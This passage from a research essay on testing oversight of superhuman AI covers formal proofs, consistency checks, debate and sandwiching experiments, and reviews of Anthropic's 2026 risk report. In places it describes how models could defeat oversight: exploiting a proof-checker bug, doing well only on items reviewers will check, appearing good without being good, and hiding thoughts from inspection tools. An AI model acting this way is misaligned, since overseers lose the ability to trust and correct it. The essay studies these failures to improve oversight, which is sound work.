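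Choosing between answers that people and models had already given did not work well either. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. They tried several selection rules on each and kept the one that did best on the test questions. Even with that advantage, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using whichever party was more accurate. A rule based on the content of the question caught more of the model's errors than one based on how consistently the model answered, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers.

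People and models therefore have different strengths, but nobody in this study found a reliable way to tell which to believe on a particular question. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for a judgement before they see the model's advice, or giving them search results and other evidence without the model's verdict. They want researchers to test these ideas on questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly, because a system that consults people only when the model is unsure might never ask them about those questions.

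## How can oversight be tested when the model exceeds every available judge?

Researchers need correct answers to find the questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly. These answers are harder to get where models have overtaken the experts, as on GPQA, or have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before. Experimenters in these fields no longer have to hide a text or limit time to weaken the overseer, because anyone they could recruit is already weaker than the model. But they need ground truth that doesn't depend on a person being better than the model, and at least four sources can provide it.

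| Source of ground truth | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | A proof is valid | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Consistency between answers | At least one of several answers is wrong | Which one, and whether consistent answers are right |
| The outcome of a game | Which player is stronger | Whether a particular move was good |
| Recorded facts that people find hard to infer | Whether each answer is right | How overseers would do where no record exists |

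### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

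AI systems now also find proofs that nobody had, as in the recent case of the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample by an unreleased Claude model, so the answer is no.

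Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and outsiders could rerun the Lean version. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes one such rerun, in which three separate checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, a broader class for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. All three checkers could have accepted a proof about the wrong kind of space, which would have settled nothing new.

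Nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, wrote the proof with Claude and published it in November as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted it. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, does not understand the proof but is more confident in it than in any other. There is also little doubt that it proves the right statement, because Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed.

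Overseers can therefore be sure that superhuman work is correct without being able to follow it, though they may still want to follow it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic but expects that reaching human understanding will be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for the problem, and the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

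### What people still have to judge

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but the conclusion itself may be misstated. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible but mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem: if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

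If a mistake makes the formal statement of a theorem false, people will notice, because no proof of it will pass the checker. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, if the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only *n* = 4, the checker would accept a proof of a case that Fermat himself proved in the seventeenth century.

Reading the statement can be a large job. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups involved. Readers may also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that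 it did.

OpenAI's proof on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, establishes that the pure form of the theory exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was whether the theorem was the one announced. The committee of five outside experts that reviewed the proof spent early November comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

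To notice the weakness, the committee had to know what Yang–Mills theory is, but not how to construct it. This is encouraging for human oversight, since people may be able to say exactly what they want from a system even when they could not produce it themselves. However, the five reviewers were specialists and the announcement concerned a single famous problem, and few AI-written theorems will get that much attention.

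The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. A checker does not test whether an argument is new. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 turned out to be in earlier papers.

Overseers also need some assurance that the checker works. Lean relies on a small central program, the kernel, to approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who develops Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The usual defence is to run several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner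 has also written a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof.

Even running a checker can require more computing power than an individual has. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at the Fermat proof, the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic supplied.

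Researchers could also use such proofs to test oversight. They would give mathematicians AI-written papers in ordinary mathematical prose, some with planted errors, and withhold the formal versions. The mathematicians would decide which arguments hold, with or without help such as debate, and the researchers would score their decisions against the checker's results. In a second version, the mathematicians would look for deliberately weakened formal statements. Researchers could also use real errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its papers within a day. None of the three had a Lean version, and the fault was a sign error, which a checker would catch.

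### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is responding to a related problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers solving important open problems they don't understand. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC lists 1,665 submissions for that year.

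The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make the papers and authors' names public. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI presenter, and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

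The video tests the author's understanding rather than the theorem, since a speaker may explain a correct proof badly or a wrong one fluently. But a good talk is evidence that at least one person can answer questions about the result, and a Lean file does not provide that evidence.

The limit on submissions addresses a gap in speed, since papers can be written faster than reviewers can read them. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have to read about 17. Authors and reviewers may both use language models, so the reviewers will partly depend on the same kind of tool that increased their workload. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and decisions on papers are not due until February 2027.

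### Catching a model in a contradiction

Where no checker exists, researchers can still look for answers that cannot all be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and people can see this without waiting for the tournament or knowing much about football.

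The general method is to find inputs whose correct answers must stand in some known relation, even though the answers themselves are unknown, and then test whether the model's answers stand in that relation. The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If two chess positions are equivalent, they have the same true value, so when a program gives them the values *v*₁ and *v*₂:

**larger of the two errors ≥ |*v*₁ − *v*₂| ÷ 2**

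Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. On 200,000 such positions, these changes moved Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of these 180, at least one of Leela's ratings must have been off by more than 0.25.

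Another test compared Leela's rating of a position before and after the move it recommended. The rating should hardly change if that move is the best one. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% once Black had made the recommended move. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

Having Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions where Leela's evaluations contradict each other found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

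The researchers also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of tests in which the contradiction exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
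| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are old and neither was a superhuman forecaster, but the better model improved much less on the most complicated check than on the simpler ones. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks could therefore keep finding errors as models improve.

Passing the checks is weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. A forecaster that answered "50%" to every question about an event would satisfy the first two rules and Bayes' rule without any information about the event. Developers could also remove only the contradictions that researchers look for. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

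When a model contradicts itself, it has certainly made a mistake, so researchers could test an oversight method by counting how many of these cases an overseer finds with it. They would have no way to count the mistakes the overseer misses when the model is consistently wrong, and those may matter most.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In chess, the results of a program's games show that it is stronger than any human player, even though nobody can say for certain whether most of its moves are correct. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used such a program in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* to study whether people can learn from a system that is better than all of them.

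AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it preferred from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and that seemed to be missing from human play.

Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first set, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

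This experiment changes the overseer instead of the model. It suggests that training can close a small part of what the earlier test classifies as a gap in skill, even when no human teacher has the skill. But only four players took part, and no comparison group practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the type of puzzle.

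Scoring people by AlphaZero's moves also assumes that those moves are right. Leela's blunder and the Go programs that lose to amateurs using the right trick are reasons for caution. A player who imitated such a system perfectly would get full marks while repeating its mistakes. For positions with very few pieces, researchers could avoid this problem by using databases that contain the result of perfect play.

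### Facts that the experimenters have on record

Some questions have simple answers that people are bad at working out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used the task of guessing a blogger's gender from their writing. Each blogger's gender was on record, but people who could read the whole text were right only about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin flip.

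The study tested a way of training a model without human labels. The model labels a set of examples itself, and a search procedure revises the labels to make each one as predictable as possible from the others, while removing logical contradictions. The researchers then train the model on the revised labels. On the blog posts, the model reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as after training on the true answers.

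Human judges would have had trouble recognising this success. Suppose people are right on 60% of posts, the model is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on 56% of posts: 48% where both are right and 8% where both are wrong. Anyone who used people's guesses as the answer key would conclude that the model was barely better than chance, and would give a score of 100% to a model that copied every human mistake.

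The gap here is real, since the researchers did not have to hide anything an ordinary reader would need, but it is narrow. Guessing gender from style depends on faint statistical regularities, whereas reviewing a program or a medical plan depends on following an argument. The method can also find only distinctions that already make sense to the model. It could not discover an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for poems that mention the sun, so somebody would have to tell the model about it.

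### Are these the tasks that need overseers least?

One objection to all of these tests is that they use what Bowkis and colleagues call "crisp" tasks, which need human judgement least. A method that works for proofs may fail on fuzzy work such as safety research or policy advice.

Part of the answer is that only the experimenter needs a way to check the model's work. A mathematician who judges an AI-written proof without seeing the proof checker's verdict is in much the same position as an overseer who has no checker. The experimenter can then compare the mathematician's judgment with the verdict to measure how well the mathematician's method works, just as earlier experiments used an answer key. The test is valid only if the method doesn't use the check. Anthropic's automated researchers broke that condition when they tested programs by running them instead of learning from the weak supervisor's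 labels.

Whether an answer can be checked also depends on when someone needs it. Nobody can verify a forecast for 2030 today, but researchers can record an overseer's judgement of it now and score that judgement in 2030. A task may also be only partly checkable. In the work on Yang–Mills theory, the computer settled whether the proof was valid, but people had to judge what the theorem meant and whom to credit. Experimenters could study such judgements by weakening a statement or removing a citation, because they would know what they had changed.

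The objection is still partly right, because a step in a formal proof is either valid or not, while two careful people may disagree about whether a policy is wise. Models may also behave differently on the two kinds of work, since developers can use reinforcement learning to reward correct proofs and working code directly but have to rely on approval for much other work.

An oversight method's failure on a checkable task is more informative than its success. If mathematicians using the method cannot pick out flawed proofs, there is little reason to trust it to find flaws in a plan for making an AI system safe. Success would still leave open whether the method works when experts disagree about what counts as a flaw.

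## Does success at one gap predict success at a larger one?

When researchers write that an oversight method "scales", they may mean that it will keep working as the model gets further ahead of its overseer in the ability they tested. They may also mean that it will work across the same gap when both model and overseer are more capable, or across a gap in a different ability. Each is a prediction about an untested case and needs its own evidence.

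### Three predictions in one word

To predict whether a method will work across a *wider gap of the same kind*, researchers need results at several widths, with nothing else changing. At least one gap should be wide enough for the method to start failing, because a run of successes shows only that the limit lies beyond the widest gap tested. The results also have to come from the task the prediction is about. When Burns and colleagues gave weak supervisors larger and larger students, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles, so neither trend could have predicted the other.

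*The same gap between more capable parties* matters because the overseers of future models may themselves be AI systems far stronger than today's. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied show what this prediction depends on. Let *x* be the overseer's general Elo and *g* the adversary's lead over it. Suppose each side's domain rating rises with its general Elo along a straight line, with slope *a* for the overseer and slope *b* for the adversary. Then:

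**overseer's domain lead = constant + (a − b) × x − b × g**

If the slopes are equal, *x* drops out and only the gap matters. If they differ, the same gap becomes easier or harder to oversee as both parties improve. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, raising both parties by 400 points lowers the overseer's rating by 200 points relative to the other party's, so an overseer that won half its contests would now win 24%.

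The slopes in Backdoor Code differed in this direction, while those in the other three games favoured the overseer. Researchers can check the prediction by testing pairs with the same gap at several levels of ability. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so researchers should also check whether this happens with the overseer and the model it oversees. If it does, a more capable overseer might miss the same things as that model.

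To learn whether a method works for a different kind of gap, researchers have to vary the ability that separates the model from its overseer. Kenton and colleagues did this for debate and found that it helped much less when nothing was hidden from the judges. They could not have found this by only making the hidden articles longer.

Testing whether success at a gap in knowledge predicts success at a gap in strategic ability would take a similar experiment. Researchers would make a model better, in stages, at getting bad work approved, while keeping its skill at the task the same. Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment came close to this design, but it compared models only before and after training.

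### Three measurements and a forecast

Suppose an overseer succeeds in 95% of trials when the model's rating is 100 points above its own, 90% at 200 points and 85% at 300. If success kept falling by five percentage points for every 100 rating points, it would be 50% at a gap of 1,000.

Other curves fit the same results just as well. The table compares the straight line with an Elo curve and with a curve that follows the line at first and then drops sharply.

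| Gap | Straight line | Elo curve | Line with a sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 200 (tested) | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 300 (tested) | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| 400 | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| 500 | 75% | 62% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 7% | 0% |

The third curve multiplies the straight line by a factor that stays close to 1 until the gap approaches 500 and then falls to almost nothing:

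**success (%) = (100 − gap ÷ 20) ÷ (1 + e^((gap − 500) ÷ 20))**

All three curves match the tested results to within a percentage point. A fourth test at 400 would help somewhat to distinguish the Elo curve from the straight line, but would hardly help to detect the coming drop. The Elo curve changes smoothly throughout, yet it predicts 7% where the straight line predicts 50%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which curve the researcher chose.

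Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the true relation were a straight line and the researchers ran 100 trials at each of the three gaps, the 95% range for their forecast at a gap of 1,000 would be about 16% to 84%. More trials would narrow that range but would not show whether the relation was in fact a straight line.

A sharp drop in success is plausible if a method works only because the model cannot yet do something. Suppose reviewers check a tenth of a model's work, and the model cannot predict which tenth. As the model improves, its errors gradually become harder to spot. But once it can predict which items the reviewers will check, it can do those well and the rest badly. If it does, the success rate the reviewers measure will rise while the real one falls sharply. Success could also stop falling if the model reaches a plateau like the one in Engels and colleagues' counting game.

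Engels and colleagues' success rates at a gap of 400 points were extrapolations too. Researchers can address this directly by testing wider gaps. Where that isn't possible, they can report forecasts from several curves that fit the data, to show how much the forecasts differ.

### The argument over Cotra's proposal

Alignment researchers were already arguing about this kind of extrapolation when Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of the proposal. John Wentworth replied to the published version.

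Yudkowsky thought sandwiching could test an important question: how can people use a system that searches for answers better than they can without getting answers that merely fool them? Researchers could try a method with people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it protected them. But he warned that success might depend on conditions that would not last. The AI might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, or might not know that more discerning people would check its answers. The researchers might have applied only a little optimisation, or tested the AI in the environment it had trained in, whereas a very capable AI could change its environment. He wanted researchers to list such conditions so that nobody would mistake a successful experiment for a solution to alignment.

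Yudkowsky also doubted that more work on existing models would turn up a method that works at every level of capability. The field had taken decades to replace one simple component of neural networks with a better one, and he expected the first very powerful systems to arrive before alignment methods had made a similar advance. Cotra was unsure whether such a method exists, but thought that if it does, this work would probably help people find it sooner. Another commenter argued that finding an insight depends partly on luck, so even one that takes decades to find on average might have a 10% to 20% chance of being found within a few years.

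Yudkowsky had more hope for methods that look inside a model, find its medical knowledge and make it use that knowledge. Cotra revised the draft to put less weight on human feedback, but worried that tools for inspecting a model's internals would stop working once the model used concepts that people don't have. Yudkowsky thought such tools would provide some warning until a model became capable enough to hide its thoughts from them. Hubinger thought that if a model was actively trying to deceive the tools, "we've already lost", and wanted to use them earlier, to design training that never produces such a model. All three expected inspection to have limits too, so it doesn't avoid the problem of extrapolation.

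Hubinger's main objection was that getting a model to give good medical advice takes a great deal of work that is specific to medicine and teaches researchers little about alignment. Hubinger would have preferred that they work on getting GPT-3 to give truthful answers in general. Cotra replied that a project about honesty might end up correcting mistakes that people can easily notice, whereas the interesting problem is to get a model to do better than its overseers. Hubinger found this persuasive but still worried about "useless product engineering". Cotra agreed that researchers should not try to make a polished product. She saw usefulness only as a sign that they had chosen a hard enough problem, and wanted them to develop general techniques and treat each task as a case study.

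Wentworth expected the most common failure to be a model that looks good to its supervisors without being good, and was especially sceptical of projects whose success is judged entirely by human feedback. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but she thought a successful sandwiching project would probably have to go beyond simple human feedback. She also thought that attempting one could lead to the conceptual progress that Wentworth thought was missing.

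This is a problem for the first prediction in particular. In a sandwiching experiment, experts can tell when a model only appears to perform well, but when the gap is too wide for any expert to check the model's work, the same failure would look like success.

### Why practise on present gaps?

Cotra's case for the work didn't depend on success rates staying the same at larger gaps. She called it a microcosm of the long-term problem and hoped for three benefits: practical know-how and infrastructure, better-behaved AI systems in the years before superintelligence, and a better chance of finding or verifying a lasting solution. Hubinger thought the first two would probably happen anyway. Cotra agreed they were likely but expected them to come a couple of years later without a deliberate push, because people could already have been doing this work and mostly weren't.

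Another commenter argued that good safety research is hard to do without feedback on whether one's ideas work, and that aligning the strongest available models is a direct way to get it. Even Yudkowsky accepted "cautious relative optimism" as a description of his view. He said that if a proposal looked as good as OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising text and Open Philanthropy did not fund it, he would look for other funders or perhaps have MIRI pay for it.

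The two sides therefore disagreed more about what a success would mean than about whether to run the experiments. The experiments produce software, trained researchers and knowledge of how methods fail, all of which remain useful even if no measured success rate carries over to a larger gap. But Yudkowsky's warning applies to anyone who treats a success as evidence that a stronger model is safe, because the experiment may have worked only under conditions that won't hold for the stronger model.

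### What uneven abilities allow and conceal

Because models' abilities are uneven, researchers can practise supervising superhuman work more realistically than they could in 2021. They can study how to supervise work that no person could have produced, such as new proofs, using models that are still worse than people at other things. If the models are worse than people at manipulation, mistakes in the experiment are less dangerous. Yudkowsky suggested that Cotra should want a system that is superhuman at engineering and below human level at modelling and manipulating people, "if such a thing is at all possible". Cotra added in a footnote that such a system might reduce the danger from other AI projects before anyone had learned to supervise superhuman models in general.

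The same unevenness makes an average gap misleading. Suppose a model leads its overseer by 50 points on each of nine abilities and by 550 points on a tenth, predicting what the overseer will check. The average gap is 100 points, and overseers in the example above succeeded 95% of the time at that gap. But if this overseer's success depends on the tenth ability, the relevant gap is 550 points, well beyond any tested. The predicted success rate at 550 points is 72.5%, 54% or 5.5%, depending on which of the three curves is used.

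Developers face this problem when they compare their own models. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, although it was better in some areas and worse in others. Two models with such a small overall difference could still differ greatly in their ability to evade monitoring.

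### "Low risk" for the models of July

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the models the company had by July 15. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In October, METR published an outside assessment of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

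The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

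Their reasoning does not extend to stronger models. A model can cause a catastrophe only if it attempts something harmful, is able to do it, and gets past whatever would stop it. If the chances of these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do the harm and the other chances stay the same, the risk rises to 2.5%, or one in 40. A more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards, which would raise the risk further.

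These figures are invented, but they show why it matters what keeps the risk low. If good safeguards keep it low, evidence about them might still be relevant to the next model. But if the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, each gain in capability removes part of the reason for judging the risk low. The July models also provided little evidence about how well oversight would work against a model that could defeat it, because the reviewers thought these models lacked much of the ability to do serious harm.

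A judgement like this also depends on measuring capability accurately, which is becoming harder. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Drawing partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, after reviewing a different part of the August report with much more access to non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

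One partial solution is to state when a judgement stops applying. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 set out conditions under which its conclusions would cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. This stops a company from applying an old conclusion to a new model by default, provided that it can tell when the conditions no longer hold. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Such a change in the model would correspond to the sharp drop in the table.

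Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught a model to do well on them. She considers it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Someone can therefore accept her case for practising on present gaps but still reject a long-range safety forecast based on the results.

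### What researchers should report

Readers could judge a claim of scalability more easily if researchers reported which ability or resource they varied, whom they compared, under what conditions, how large the gap was and over what range they tested it, and which abilities they left equal. The last of these comes closest to Yudkowsky's request, because an ability that was equal in the experiment may not be equal when people use the method on a stronger model.

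Khan and colleagues' debate experiment is useful here because the paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, is a claim about what happens as models improve.

| What to report | Khan and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| What varied | Access to a story, which only the debaters could read; separately, how persuasive the debaters were |
| Comparison group | 21 trained people and several language models as judges, compared with readers who had the whole story |
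| Conditions | Two debaters defending opposing answers, with software that verified their quotations |
| Size and range of the gap | Human judges scored 60% with only the question, and readers of the story at least 89%; the researchers tested several levels of persuasiveness but always hid the whole story |
| Abilities left equal | Skill: GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes both judge and debater, and each debater faced an equally able opponent |

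The experiment provides evidence on the first prediction as it applies to persuasiveness, because judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. It provides no evidence about wider information gaps, such as a hidden archive of 10,000 documents, where two debaters might not find the few sentences that matter. It also doesn't settle the second prediction, because that would require making judges and debaters more capable together while keeping the gap between them the same.

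The third prediction is the most relevant to superhuman systems, but the experiment can't support it because the researchers didn't vary skill, as the last row of the table shows.

The evidence suggests that when judges cannot read a short story, they reach more accurate verdicts as the debaters become more persuasive. It supports this only for debates between equally able models with verified quotations, and only up to the level of the best debaters tested.
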